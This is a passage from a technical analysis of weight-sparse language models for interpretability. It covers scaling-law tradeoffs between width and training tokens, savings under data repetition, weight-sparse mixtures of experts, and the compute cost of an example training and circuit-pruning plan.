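Small models often train past the seventy-times point, which a model with 2.1 million weights reaches after about 3 billion tokens. By then, the gains from more text are small, while the gain from widening has not changed.

The next table shows the losses that the same law, with the published T5 constants, predicts at larger widths. Every model is trained with the same dense FLOPs, so each doubling of the width cuts the training text to a quarter. Italics mark predictions outside the range of sparsity and data that the law was fitted to.

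| Widening factor f | Training tokens | Loss, K = 2.1 million | Loss, K = 85 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 billion | 2.80 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 16 billion | 2.63 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 4 billion | *2.69* | *1.89* |
| 8 | 1 billion | *2.87* | *2.10* |
| 16 | 250 million | *3.16* | *2.40* |

At equal compute, doubling the width beats the narrow dense model by 0.17 nats for the small budget, even though the computer multiplies every zero. For the large budget, the two perform about equally. Beyond a factor of two, training on less text hurts the model more than the added width helps. Interpretability researchers are interested in widths well beyond that.

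These calculations assume that fresh text is always available. When it runs out, the narrow model has to repeat its data, which makes its additional training less valuable.

Wu and colleagues studied that case and reported a much larger saving. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, a model at about 60% sparsity matched the best dense model with roughly one eighth of the training FLOPs. Refitting their law while leaving out one sparsity level at a time gave 7- to 11-fold savings.

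The paper defines both ways of counting FLOPs but does not specify which one this figure uses. A calculation from its fitted law gives a saving close to eightfold only if multiplications by zero are excluded. Including them at 60% sparsity multiplies the sparse model's FLOPs by 2.5, which reduces the saving to about threefold.

The figure also doesn't measure the benefit of widening at a fixed K. The sparse model has 0.68 billion nonzero weights, or 1.7 billion weights counting zeros, while the dense model has 2.60 billion. The dense reference is also the lowest loss that any dense model reaches on that text, whatever the compute. The last improvements on repeated text take a lot of compute, so the saving would probably be smaller against a dense model that stopped training earlier.

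### Weight-sparse mixtures of experts

Gao and colleagues propose combining weight sparsity with a mixture-of-experts design. The GPU could then efficiently skip whole experts, while the weights inside each expert stay sparse. Korznikov and colleagues note that such designs routinely make MLP layers 8 to 64 times as wide without a proportional increase in compute.

For example, the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer of the widest model on the ladder could be split into 64 experts of 128. If each token uses two experts, the dense work in the MLP falls by a factor of 32. But the attention matrices hold a third of the weight positions and every token still uses them, so the layer's total falls only by a factor of 2.8, from 12d² to 4.25d² multiplications. Saving more would require splitting attention into experts too.

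A mixture of experts does not reduce memory use, because the GPU still has to hold the weights and Adam averages of every expert. Frantar and colleagues likewise note that mixtures of experts use more memory to gain speed, whereas weight sparsity can in principle save memory and increase speed.

Using only some experts for each token might also allow a larger K before the model's neurons start to mix concepts. Gao and colleagues did not train such a model, and anyone who does will need a control model with experts and dense weights.

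### The cost of the example plan

At small scale, it is practical to include the zero weights in the computation. The example plan has 15 configurations with eight training runs each, which need about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total when every weight position is counted. An H100 working at 10–30% of its peak speed would finish in between one and three and a half days, though narrow attention heads and top-k operations could make the runs take longer. The four configurations with d = 1,024 account for about 70% of the compute, so a researcher could tune the narrower models first and start the widest ones from the best settings found there.

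Measuring the circuits may take more compute than training the models. In the method of Gao and colleagues, each pruning step processes 128 sequences of up to 256 tokens. If a pruning run takes 1,000 steps, the reduced plan of five tasks and 256 runs per task processes up to 42 billion tokens for each configuration, while training most configurations takes 8 billion. Pruning needs no weight gradients, so it uses about a third less compute per token than training, and short prompts lower the total further.

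Pruning is also the best stage for trying a sparse kernel, because it computes no weight gradient. The mask no longer changes, Adam keeps averages only for the node scores, and both remaining multiplications involve a sparse matrix.
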